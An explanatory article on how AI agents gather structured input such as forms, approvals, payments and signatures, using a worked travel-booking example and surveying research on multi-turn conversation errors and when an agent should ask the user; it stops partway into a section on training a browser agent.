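# How AI agents collect structured input from people: forms, approvals, payments, signatures and the limits of conversation

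## Why an agent that acts needs more than a chat reply

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The tools are ordinary programs that can, for example, search for flights, charge a card, send email or change a calendar. A user's first request usually leaves out things that only the user can decide, such as which flight to take or whether to accept the terms of a contract. The agent has to get these decisions from the user in a form that software can act on.

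A person uses the agent through an application, such as a phone app or a web page, which engineers call the client. The tools belong to other programs, called servers, which may also request input themselves. For each tool, the server publishes a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields the tool takes and the values each field may hold. (Model Context Protocol (2025), a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools, defines a tool in much these terms.) The client gives the model this material along with the conversation. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call containing the tool's name and a value for each field it needs. Each of these named values is called an argument. The server runs the call, and the result goes back to the model as more text.

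Some of a tool call's arguments come from earlier calls, and others have to come from the person. The agent can use conversational elicitation, asking in free text or speech and working out the value from the answer. Or it can collect structured input, meaning typed values that can be checked, such as a date from a picker or a choice from a list. AgentForms, a small commercial service, offers a simple version of structured input. An agent defines a web form with, for example, a text field for a name, an email field and a menu of three job roles. It then sends the person a link and receives the answers as named values that it can copy straight into a tool call.

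### One trip, five kinds of answer

Suppose Dana, who lives in Boston, has to visit a client in Chicago on Tuesday 12 January 2027. She asks her agent to find and pay for a flight, hire a car and get the hire agreement signed, and arrange a one-hour meeting with five people from the client's offices. The agent tells her there are flights at 8:10, 13:25 and 18:40. She replies, "Yes, the morning one is fine."

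A human assistant could work with that. The tool book_flight, which a third party built for the travel company Hopper and which the online directory Glama lists with its code, requires six arguments:

- the flight's identifier, exactly as an earlier search returned it
- the passenger's first name
- the passenger's last name
- an email address
- a telephone number
- a payment method

Dana's sentence addresses only the first of these arguments, and it describes the flight when the tool needs an identifier. The agent must have the other five on file, ask for them, or guess. The schema offers little protection because it declares all six arguments as strings, which can contain any characters. "The morning one" would pass a type check as a flight identifier, and the mistake would surface only when the booking system failed to find such a flight.

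Other booking systems are stricter about form. Travelport's *Booking API Reference*, which documents an older interface of a company that connects travel sellers to airlines, has separate fields for the carrier's code, the flight number, the departure date (year, month and day), the departure time to the second, and the city or airport code at each end. It also has separate fields for the cabin to price and the class of service to book. Dana's request doesn't settle all of these, because Chicago has two large airports and Dana hasn't mentioned a cabin. In Expedia Group's *Flight Booking API*, the address of the booking request contains a token, a string of characters that identifies one offer. An offer is more specific than a flight, since an airline may sell the same seat on the 8:10 on refundable and non-refundable terms.

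Offers also expire. According to Travelport's *Flights Booking Guide*, the company keeps search results from the older reservation networks for 12 minutes and those that come through a newer airline standard for 34 minutes. A booking in progress lapses after 30 minutes. If Dana replies "the morning one" after a forty-minute phone call, the results she is referring to will have expired. The agent has to search again, and the fare may have changed.

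Dana still shouldn't have to type airport codes. *Book a Flight (conversational flight search)*, an instruction file for agents from the corporate-card company Ramp, has the agent accept a trip in plain words and turn it into commands or tool calls, without showing the traveller either. The file also excludes some tasks, such as multi-city trips and seat changes on existing bookings. Chat can work well as the interface, provided that something underneath turns each phrase into the right value and Dana can see that value.

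It is also unclear whether her "fine" meant only that the 8:10 suits her or that the agent should go ahead and buy it. An approval applies to one action, here buying this flight for this passenger at this fare. If the fare rises by ninety dollars before the agent buys the ticket, the purchase is a different action, and her yes does not obviously cover it. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it does not prescribe how to ask for approval.

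A payment involves parties who cannot see the conversation, such as the airline and the bank. They need to know that the cardholder agreed to the charge, and to what exact amount. A typed "yes" is weak evidence that the cardholder agreed, because anyone holding Dana's unlocked phone could have typed it, and it doesn't show what amount she agreed to. This is why a consumer service may show the total and then ask for a fingerprint.

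The amount is only one of many terms in the car-hire agreement. Months later, perhaps in a dispute over damage, the hire company may have to show that Dana herself agreed to a particular text. It therefore needs an identified signer and a text that has not changed since she signed it. Suppose the agent summarises the agreement in chat as "standard terms, $500 excess" (the excess is the part of any damage bill that the hirer pays) and Dana replies that she is happy with it. She has agreed to the summary, but her reply does not settle whether she accepted any clause it left out.

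The meeting differs from the rest because no single answer can complete it. The agent needs an hour when Dana and all five other people are free. Four people might offer two o'clock while the fifth can do only mornings, so the agent could get a clear, valid reply from everyone and still have no time that works. It also needs a date, start time, length and time zone from each person so that it can compare their replies. Without those details, it can't check "Tuesday afternoon mostly works" against anyone else's diary.

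Xie and Xie (2026), in *Software as Content*, make a general complaint about chat that applies to this trip. Often a person just wants to adjust some value ("cheaper", "closer to the airport"), but in chat she has to put this into a sentence, which the agent must then interpret. The chat box also doesn't show which changes are possible, whereas filters and buttons would let her recognise an option instead of having to think of one. Their argument is about design, and they support it with worked scenarios. They keep natural language as a second channel, because no set of controls can anticipate everything that someone may want to say.

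### Forms before agents

Getting people to answer in a format that a system can process is a much older problem than AI. A printed form puts each fact in a labelled box so that a clerk who has never met the applicant can act on it. Web forms, which spread in the 1990s, kept the boxes and moved some of the checking to the moment of entry. A page can stop the user from continuing while a required field is blank, and a date picker cannot produce 31 February. With both kinds of form, somebody set the questions in advance, and the person filling in the form had to fit her wishes to the boxes.

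Telephone systems then tried to fill forms by voice. Work on a language for such systems began in a project at AT&T in 1995 and led to *Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004), published by the web standards body W3C. A VoiceXML form consists mainly of fields, each with a variable to hold the answer, a prompt to play to the caller, and usually a grammar, which is a list or pattern of acceptable answers. The program running the form repeatedly selects the first field that has no value, plays its prompt, waits for speech or key presses, compares the input with the active grammars, and stores the value if one of them matches. When every field is full, the form typically submits the values to a server. In one of the standard's opening examples, the system offers coffee, tea, milk or nothing. If a caller asks for orange juice, the system says it did not understand and repeats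 the question.

Callers do not always answer one question at a time, so the standard allows a grammar to cover a whole form. One utterance can then fill several fields, and code can fill in a missing field with an assumed value. In the standard's example of a weather service, if a caller says only "Los Angeles", the code assumes the state is California because most of the customers are there, according to a comment in the code. The system then reads the city and state back and asks whether they are right. An agent that fills in Dana's home airport is making the same kind of assumption.

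Reading input back can also fail to catch errors. In another of the standard's examples, a caller keys in the fifteen digits of an American Express number, the system reads back sixteen and asks whether they are correct, and the caller says yes. The extra digit looks like an editing mistake, but a real caller could easily miss one at the end of a long string.

A language model removes the most irritating feature of these systems because it can interpret almost any phrasing, but it also removes a safeguard. The drinks form could never send "orange juice" to the server, because its grammar did not allow it. If a model replaces the grammar, something else has to set an equally firm limit. The schema is the natural candidate, provided its author has listed the permitted values instead of just writing "string".

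Researchers in human-computer interaction have argued about whether people should hand tasks to software at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records two public debates between the two researchers. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in quick, small and reversible steps, and see the result within about a tenth of a second. His central concern was responsibility. He held that people who can see their options and predict what their actions will do are willing to answer for their decisions, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermines this sense of responsibility.

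Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory used "software agent" to mean a program that has information about a user's habits, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. Her agents had no language model, and most did not handle natural language. She compared such a program to a travel agent who buys a ticket based on what he knows about a customer's preferences. She argued for delegation partly because the web had grown too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, and partly because people do not want to do some jobs, however good the controls. She said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine.

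Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary and insisted that users must understand their agents and never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted that adaptive algorithms might be useful behind the interface, as long as the interface itself stayed predictable. Maes's closest example to a modern purchasing agent is already almost a form. In Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at MIT, a user could send an agent to sell a second-hand CD with an opening price of $12, a minimum of $9, a deadline of two months, and a bargaining style that held out on price until near the end. The agent had discretion over the haggling, within limits that its owner had stated as exact values.

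An audience member asked how their positions applied to cockpits and medical systems, where mistakes matter. Maes answered that she had chosen applications in which errors do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. An agent that suggests a dull web page wastes a moment, but one that books Dana on the wrong flight spends her money and may make her miss the meeting.

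Consumer products now go beyond the scope to which Maes limited herself. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots for work that includes scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Dots first came with a $100-a-month subscription, and on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Their competitors include Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct. The potential audience is large, as 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

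These agents also keep working when nobody is talking to them. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The request for a decision may therefore reach someone who is busy with something else and has no conversation open to explain it.

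For now, users must approve each purchase made through OpenAI's payment service. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company expects people eventually to hand purchases over entirely, after setting limits on spending, categories or time periods. Kasbah's sellers similarly gave their agents a price floor and a deadline, though they could lose at most a few dollars on a CD.

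## What goes wrong when details are collected turn by turn in conversation

To hire a car for Dana, the agent needs about eight details: the place, date and time of both collection and return, the size of the car, and the driver's age. Suppose it asks for them in chat, a few at a time. Each answer can go wrong at five steps between Dana's memory and a named argument of a tool call, and the return time illustrates all five.

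Dana first has to recall the detail. She knows when her meeting ends, but she may forget that she promised a colleague a lift afterwards. She then has to put it into words, and "back by five" could mean that the car reaches the depot at five or that she reaches the airport at five. The model has to work out that she means 5 p.m. on Tuesday in Chicago time, which is an hour behind her Boston calendar. It has to retain 17:00 while the conversation moves on to insurance and luggage, and replace it if Dana changes her mind. If she asks "Could we make it seven?", the value should become 19:00 if she then says "Yes, do that" but stay at 17:00 if she says "No, leave it".

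A failure at any of these steps can produce a time that is valid but wrong. The hire company's software might reject "fiveish", but it would accept 16:00. The booking then goes through, and Dana learns of the mistake when she pays a late fee.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each detail comes through all five steps correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight details are correct is 0.97^8, or about 78%, so more than one booking in five would contain at least one wrong argument. With twenty details, as in a long insurance claim, the chance falls to 54%. To get all eight right in 95% of bookings, the agent would need to capture each one correctly 99.4% of the time.

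Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that mistakes the day will probably get both the collection date and the return date wrong, and when errors cluster like this, more of the other bookings are fully correct. If each detail is right 97% of the time, the share of fully correct bookings could be anywhere from 76%, if no two errors fall in the same booking, to 97%, if the details in each booking are either all right or all wrong.

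The formula's bigger weakness is that it treats the 97% as fixed. In experiments, a model's chance of using a detail correctly depends heavily on whether the detail arrives with the others or in a later message.

### One instruction in several pieces

The best-known of these experiments tested models that are now outdated, but later studies reuse its method. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. For example, a maths problem about a boy making snowballs became an opening question (how long until he is ready?) followed by separate messages saying how fast he makes them, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Another language model, given all the pieces, played the user and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. The conversation ended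 when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so an early wrong answer did not count against a model that later got it right.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90% when the model received the whole instruction at once to 65% when it received the instruction in pieces. The paper also reports an average loss of 39%, calculated by averaging each model's relative drop across six tasks, two of which had low scores to begin with. On the task that required writing tool calls, as Dana's agent must, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8% with the whole instruction and 36.3% with the pieces.

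Splitting an instruction into pieces also rewords it, which might lose information. To check this, Laban and colleagues ran a control that gave the model all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list in a single message. Average performance was 95.1% of the score on the original instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.1% on tool calls. Because the control uses the same pieces, it separates the small effect of rewording from the effect of delivering the details over several turns.

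They also separated ability from consistency by running every conversation ten times. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score for an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability, and the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction averaged 50 points. Given the same details from Dana, an agent like this could book her car correctly in one conversation and wrongly in another. Removing the deliberate randomness from text generation did not fix the problem. For GPT-4o, it cut unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instruction came whole, but left it at about 30 points when the instruction came in pieces.

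Laban and colleagues attributed the losses to several model behaviors. Models proposed complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those answers even after new details contradicted them. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies introduced more assumptions. In a smaller test with two models, the researchers split the same tasks into two to eight pieces. Reliability dropped with just two pieces, and splitting the tasks further made little difference. If each detail carried a fixed error rate, reliability would not have dropped, because the details were the same.

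### What newer models still get wrong

People also revise what they have said and switch tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations that include both. They put a question with a checkable answer at the final turn and wrote earlier turns that could plausibly lead to it. In the main test, the user added details twice, revised details twice and switched tasks twice. Dana switches tasks when she moves from the flight to the car, and the date and city carry over.

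When details came over several turns instead of in one message, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on searches and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost between 2% and 22% of its single-message score, depending on the task. Tack and colleagues put the relative drops at up to about 30%, such as DeepSeek V3.2's fall from 76% to 53% on database queries, but some drops in their results are larger, particularly in search. Three models scored zero on the software repairs. They attribute this at least partly to a cap on tool calls, which some agents used up while exploring the code, so the zeros are weak evidence that the models misunderstood the user.

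In maths, switching tasks lowered scores the most. GPT-5.5 still scored 96% when the user only added details and 97% when the user only revised them, but 87.5% when the user switched tasks. Tack and colleagues also asked an older model, GPT-5.1, to state after every turn what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time with two additions, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches. In the search task, however, additions alone lowered GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%.

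*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Dana's "Could we make it seven?". The researchers built a test called Intent-Eval from 414 tasks and ran it on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. In one of the tool-call tasks, a user asks for the areas of three triangular gardens, one with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, and then suggests a height of 6. The correct call contains 6 if the user then accepts the change and 5 if the user drops it. Each task has matched versions that differ only in what the user does about one such detail. The researchers also rewrote most versions so that each fits in a single message. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

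| What the user does | All in one message | Spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Also asks two clarifying questions that change nothing | not tested | 51.0 |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2 | 47.4 |

Spreading the task over several turns lowers scores by 36 points, far more than anything the user does about the change. Scores fall another 8 points when the user rejects a proposal, but more than half of that drop also occurs when the user only asks harmless questions, so the rejection itself accounts for less than 4 points. The revised tasks are no harder in themselves, since models scored 90.9% when a single message stated the revised task directly.

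The researchers suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in force, and the wrong answers fit this explanation. Among tasks that a model solved when no change was proposed but failed after a proposed change was rejected, the rejected value appeared in 60% of the wrong answers. After an accepted change, the old value appeared in 31% of the new errors. The presence of such a value does not prove that it caused the error. Repetition makes the problem worse. In a test with four models, four rounds of proposing and rejecting changes lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of neutral questions.

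The drop in score varies by model and task. On tool calls, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 95% to 51% when the task came in pieces, but a rejected proposal did not lower its score further. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 87% to 41%, and to 34% after a rejection. But on programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 85% in every multi-turn condition, which Intent-Eval suggests may reflect recent progress in conversational coding.

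The 36-point loss is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's 96% in maths after two additions. The difference may arise partly because Intent-Eval releases every piece of a task separately and scores only the last reply, whereas the conversations with two additions had just three user turns.

An agent that searches before each reply can still give worse answers when a question is split across several turns. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested this with 750 questions that each require several facts, ten models and 1.5 million simulated conversations. They scored answers by their word overlap with the correct one. Without search, splitting the question lowered the score by 17%. With a search before each reply, the loss was 11.7% if the query contained everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% if it contained only the latest message.

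They used the all-at-once control to separate the loss caused by rewording from the loss caused by spreading clues over turns. For search methods that match the user's wording closely, most of the loss came from rewording, because a conversational phrase retrieves different documents than a precise question does. Methods that first use a model to pick out names and keywords were much less sensitive to wording, but lost more when the clues were spread over turns. Even when the full question and the split question both led to all the necessary passages, the split version scored 11.6 points lower.

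### Is the fault in the model or in what people say?

Laban and colleagues treat the loss as a shortcoming of models and call on developers to make them more reliable over several turns. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that people express what they want in short phrases that can mean many different things. A model that lacks the missing information falls back on what an average user would want. In their view, a larger model will only get better at guessing what that average user wants, and they note that strong and weak models in the 2025 experiment lost similar proportions of their scores.

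They also defend early guessing. Training rewards models for being helpful, so a provisional answer is a sensible response to an incomplete request. Problems arise when the user's next message doesn't mention the guess. Suppose the agent drafts a 24-hour hire of a compact car and Dana replies only, "I'm 34, by the way." The agent may take this as agreement to the draft, when she was only answering the question she remembered.

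This is a plausible account of real conversations, but it explains the experiments less well. By the end of a split conversation the model has received every piece, and the all-at-once control shows that those pieces are enough to solve the task. Missing information explains another result from Laban and colleagues even less well. When they ended the split conversation with a message restating every piece, GPT-4o scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it received all the pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. The last message held the same details in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have caused some of the loss in performance.

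Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, attribute the loss to the model's own earlier replies. A wrong assumption in an early reply becomes part of the text from which the model writes its later ones. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond mid-conversation more as it would without its earlier replies, and to give a final answer closer to the one it would write from a clean statement of the whole task. Accuracy on tasks split across turns rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while results on complete instructions changed by no more than 2.3 points. The gain supports their explanation, but the training changed several things at once, and how much of the loss the replies explain is still unknown. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) addresses that question directly by examining how far a model's accumulated replies affect what it does next.

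Both explanations can be true. Tests in which a simulated user has a complete list of facts can show that a model is weak at combining them. A real user may also leave facts out, and no model can solve that problem by reading more carefully.

### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to repeat the details. Restating them all in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on split conversations from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the agent has to know which message will be the last. Laban and colleagues also tested a more realistic version, in which every message repeats all the earlier ones, and GPT-4o reached only 65.3%. Newer models benefit too. When Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the user's current wishes at every turn, its score on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single message. A real agent would have to write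 that summary itself and could get it wrong. Handa and Azad found that repetition could close the gap completely for the search methods least sensitive to wording.

Liu and colleagues put a mediating model between the user and the model that does the task. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following rules that another model drew from pairs of failed conversations and successful single messages. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6% on tasks with instructions split across turns, compared with 92.7% when it received the full instruction at once. On tool calls, its score rose from 35.6% to 76.2%. Ordinary summaries and a memory system that stored facts about the user helped much less. On GPT-4o-mini, summaries raised the average score from 53.6% to 54.7% and the memory system raised it to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%.

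Liu and colleagues take this as support for their view that the gap lies in meaning. But the mediator also gives the working model a fresh request without the old replies, and one of its rules is to ignore what the assistant said. The improvement could therefore come from a better reading of the user, a cleaner history, or both. The test also used simulated users, so it provides little evidence about whether the mediator can learn a particular person's habits.

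Training has produced the largest recoveries, so far on small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) observe that a model which solves a problem given in one message already has the necessary ability. They first train the model on conversations where the right response to an incomplete problem is to wait or ask for the missing detail. They then use one copy of the model, which sees the complete problem, to teach another, which sees the pieces and its own earlier replies. This training reduces the difference between the probabilities that the two copies give to each successive word of the final answer.

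After training, five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters solved maths problems split across messages with 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on split problems, compared with its original 71.5% when given all the pieces at once. The first stage of training, which taught it to wait, raised its accuracy to 55.6%, less than half of the total gain. With a little extra training, the models also improved greatly on tool calls, partly because they learned the exact format. The test rejects calls that are right in substance but wrong in form.

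Simply telling a model to wait was much less dependable. An instruction to wait until the user had given every necessary value raised Phi-4's accuracy from 61.2% to 67.9% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 44.7% to 31.3%. When Llama-3.1-8B was left to judge for itself whether it had enough information, its accuracy fell to 4.4%.

Corrections are a harder test for training. Chen, Wu and Leskovec tried a user who gave false values and later corrected them. Their trained Llama model scored 69.5%, against 71.0% with a user who made no mistakes, but they used only 20 problems. Intent-Eval trained models specifically to follow whatever still applied after the user's decision. Averaged over four models, accuracy rose by 11 points overall and by 21 points on tool calls, but one of the four, Qwen3-8B, fell from 38% to 23% on maths after a rejected change. Most companies that build agents on someone else's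 model can't retrain it, but they can keep the collected values outside the conversation and give the model a clean copy when it is time to act.

### What the person can see and correct

The simulated users in these experiments start with a complete written list, so they never forget a detail, and they rarely misread a question. The tests therefore cover how agents interpret, retain and replace details, but leave out most of what can go wrong while a person recalls a detail and puts it into words.

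Chat makes both of these harder, according to Xie and Xie. They describe it as a serial text channel, where each side can only send one message after another. If Dana wants to compare hire cars by price, excess and fuel policy, she has to find each figure in a different paragraph and remember it, whereas a table would let her read down a column. A list of depots doesn't show her which one is near the client, as a map would. Because the chat box doesn't list her options, she may never think of returning the car to a different depot.

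The conversation record is also hard to use. Xie and Xie call it append-only, meaning people can add to it but cannot reorganise what is already there. Some products keep a document beside the chat, but Xie and Xie note that the user typically still has to describe a change in words and wait for the model to make it.

*Capture Rich Data within Agent Conversations by Using Discovery Framework* (Bhansali, 2026), a post on the Salesforce developers' blog, describes similar problems in banking. Customers who dispute a card payment must answer a questionnaire that varies with the card network's rules. If the agent asks the questions only in conversation, customers can't go back to change an answer, and a long questionnaire needs a way to save and resume. The agent may also paraphrase a question and get the wrong answer. If "Did you authorise this payment?" becomes "Do you recognise this payment?",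 a customer who knows the shop but never agreed to the charge will say yes. Bhansali recommends a form instead, but Salesforce sells that form and the post gives no error rates. The form doesn't work by voice or text message, where conversation may be the only option, and conversation can also take in answers that a form's designer didn't expect.

The lack of a way to go back matters because of what Intent-Eval found about changes of mind. On a form, Dana would overwrite the old return time. In chat, she has to send another message, and the old time stays in the text the model reads. If she scrolls up to check, she will find both 17:00 and 19:00. The time that gets used is the one in the tool call, which she may never see.

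## How an agent decides whether to ask, and what to ask

Each question an agent asks Dana is another chance to get a value wrong, so the agent should first look for the value elsewhere. Suppose this time she hasn't seen a list of flights and writes only, "Get me on the morning flight to Chicago on the 12th."

The agent starts by listing the arguments the action needs, such as the six that book_flight takes. It then fills in what it can from the request and its records. The request gives the date and the destination to search for, and Dana's profile holds her home city, name, email address and telephone number. Records can be wrong. If the profile has "Dana" and her driving licence has "Danielle", the booking software will accept the name, but the mismatch will cause trouble at the airport.

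Next, the agent infers what it safely can. Dana has two cards on file and paid for her last twelve work trips with the company card. A visit to a client is a work trip, and if the agent charges the wrong card, she only has to file an expense claim, so it can pick the company card. Two flights leave that morning, at 6:05 and 8:10. Dana usually takes the later one, but the agent doesn't know when the client expects her, so the flight is the one detail it may have to ask about.

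If the agent notes whether each value came from the request, a record or an inference, the client can show Dana the guesses separately from what she wrote.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz, describes LookOut, a scheduling program that he and colleagues at Microsoft Research built on top of the Outlook calendar. When a user opened an email, LookOut looked for a meeting in it and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit before saving. It read "tomorrow" in a message written yesterday as today. If it couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred a program that does less, but does it correctly, to one that makes a precise guess the user has to undo.

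### What a wrong guess costs

LookOut also had to decide whether to step in. A classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something or look at the calendar. Depending on that probability, the program did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

To choose among these options, Horvitz assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user has the goal in question, the expected utilities of acting and asking are:

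- acting: p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)
- asking: p × u(ask, goal) + (1 − p) × u(ask, no goal)

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against p. Acting is usually better than asking when the user has the goal, because it avoids an unnecessary question, and worse when the user doesn't. The lines for acting and asking therefore cross at some value of p, and the program should ask when p is below that threshold but above a second, lower one, where doing nothing becomes better than asking. The lower threshold matters for agents that volunteer their help, such as a Dot that notices a price drop and could mention it or keep quiet.

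For a missing argument, the sums become simpler. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is right. Suppose a right guess costs nothing, a wrong one costs L, and a question costs c whatever the answer. The expected cost of guessing is then (1 − p) × L, and the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

For the two morning flights, the agent estimates from Dana's past trips a 0.9 chance that she wants the 8:10. The ticket is nonrefundable, so a wrong guess loses the full $450 fare. Asking her takes time and patience worth perhaps $2. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × $450 = $45, far more than $2, so the agent should ask. It should book without asking only if the chance of being right is above 1 − 2/450, or about 99.6%.

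Under the same rule, the agent shouldn't ask about the seat. If a window seat is right 70% of the time and the wrong seat would bother Dana as much as losing $3, the expected loss from booking a window seat without asking is 90 cents.

The agent can also reduce the loss from a wrong guess. If the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours and the agent tells Dana at once what it has booked, fixing a mistake might take $5 worth of her effort. The expected loss is then 50 cents, and booking first becomes the better choice. This works only if she reads the message before the 24 hours run out.

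Horvitz notes that an unwanted intervention does more harm when the user is deep in another task. His team measured how long people spent on a message before turning to the calendar and found that longer messages took longer, up to a point. LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If the user ignored a question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. Users could also set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. The paper doesn't compare LookOut with a version that always asked or never asked, so it is evidence that a program can run on such a rule, but not that users were better off.

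### Where the rule breaks

The least trustworthy number in the rule is p. LookOut's classifier produced a probability and kept learning from what the user did next. A language model doesn't provide a similar probability for each argument it fills in. Engineers can have the model state its confidence, or run it several times and count how often it picks the same flight. But if the model always assumes the later flight, that count will be high even when Dana needs the 6:05.

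The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that guesses given a 90% chance of being right are right 90% of the time. Suppose the model assigns 99.9% to guesses that are right only 90% of the time. The agent then calculates an expected loss of 45 cents and books without asking, although the true expected loss is $45. Nobody can tell that p is wrong until the wrong tickets start to appear.

Calibration is hard to check for expensive actions because the threshold is so close to certainty. To be 95% confident that the agent guesses wrong less than 0.44% of the time, a developer would need to see about 670 independent bookings without a mistake. For such actions, it may be wiser to make the agent ask every time than to rely on p. Horvitz allowed for this by letting designers or users set the threshold directly, without calculating utilities.

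Models may also be bad at estimating what information they lack, as Chen, Wu and Leskovec found with a small model. Larger models may do better, but a developer would have to test that before using the models' estimates to decide on a $450 purchase.

The simple rule also assumes that asking always produces the right value. If the wrong value reaches the tool call with probability e, the expected cost of asking is c + e × L, and the condition becomes (1 − p − e) × L > c. With the 3% error rate used earlier for the car hire, a question about the flight reduces the expected loss by $31.50, still well above the $2 cost of asking. But if the guess is already right 97% of the time, a question with a 3% error rate gains nothing. Two buttons marked 6:05 and 8:10 would lead to far fewer errors than a free-text reply, so the format of a question can affect whether it is worth asking.

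If the agent applies the rule to one argument at a time, it can miss losses that add up. Suppose a booking involves ten guesses, each with an expected loss of $1. None justifies a $2 interruption, but together they cost Dana $10 on average. A single screen listing all ten for her to check might cost $3.

Some losses are hard to value, or fall on someone other than the user. There are also a few decisions the agent shouldn't guess at all. Even if it were 99.99% sure that Dana would accept the car-hire terms, she still wouldn't have accepted them. The rule works for missing facts and preferences, but it doesn't replace an approval, and it helps little when someone hasn't formed a preference yet.

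### Which question to ask first

An agent can choose a question by how much uncertainty the answer would remove. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the probabilities of the possible answers. An even choice between a window and an aisle seat has an entropy of 1 bit. The choice between the two flights, at 90% and 10%, has only 0.47 bits.

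The agent should ask the question that removes the most expected loss for the trouble it causes. If the wrong seat costs $3, asking about the seat saves Dana $1.50 on average, while asking about the flight saves her $45. An agent going by entropy alone would still ask about the seat. Entropy is a good guide only when mistakes cost about the same.

Entropy is more useful for wording a question than for deciding whether to ask one. Suppose eight flights are equally likely, so the agent has 3 bits of uncertainty about which one the person wants. "Do you want the 8:10?" removes 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no. "Morning or afternoon?" removes a full bit if the flights are split evenly between the two. A menu of all eight removes all 3 bits with one tap, though a menu would work less well with eighty flights.

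Some answers also determine more than one argument. If the agent asks Dana what time the client expects her, her reply may determine both her flight and the time she collects the car. The answer to "Is your company paying?" may determine the card, the class of travel and the address for the receipt.

An agent should ask questions together when their answers don't affect one another. Suppose each interruption costs Dana $2 and each question in it another 20 cents. Asking five questions separately then costs her $11, while asking them all at once costs $3. Batching should also make the agent more accurate, because models perform much worse when details arrive over several turns. It backfires when an answer determines whether a later question applies. For example, a traveller who wants a one-way ticket shouldn't be asked about the return.

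An agent can batch only the questions it knows about. If it calls a tool with a published schema, it sees every field in advance, but a website may reveal its fields one page at a time. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft models that operate a web browser by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. On each page, the agent is supposed to enter what the user has already provided, ask for any required information that is still missing, and then move on. A five-page booking could therefore interrupt Dana five times.

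### Teaching an agent when to stop

Microsoft trained an earlier model, Fara-7B, never to take an irreversible step such as paying or submitting a form. Fara-1.5 is meant to take that step once the user has approved it. To teach it when to do so, Awadallah and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the user had authorised the step, whether they had given all the task details (such as travel dates), and whether they had given all the necessary personal information (such as an email address).

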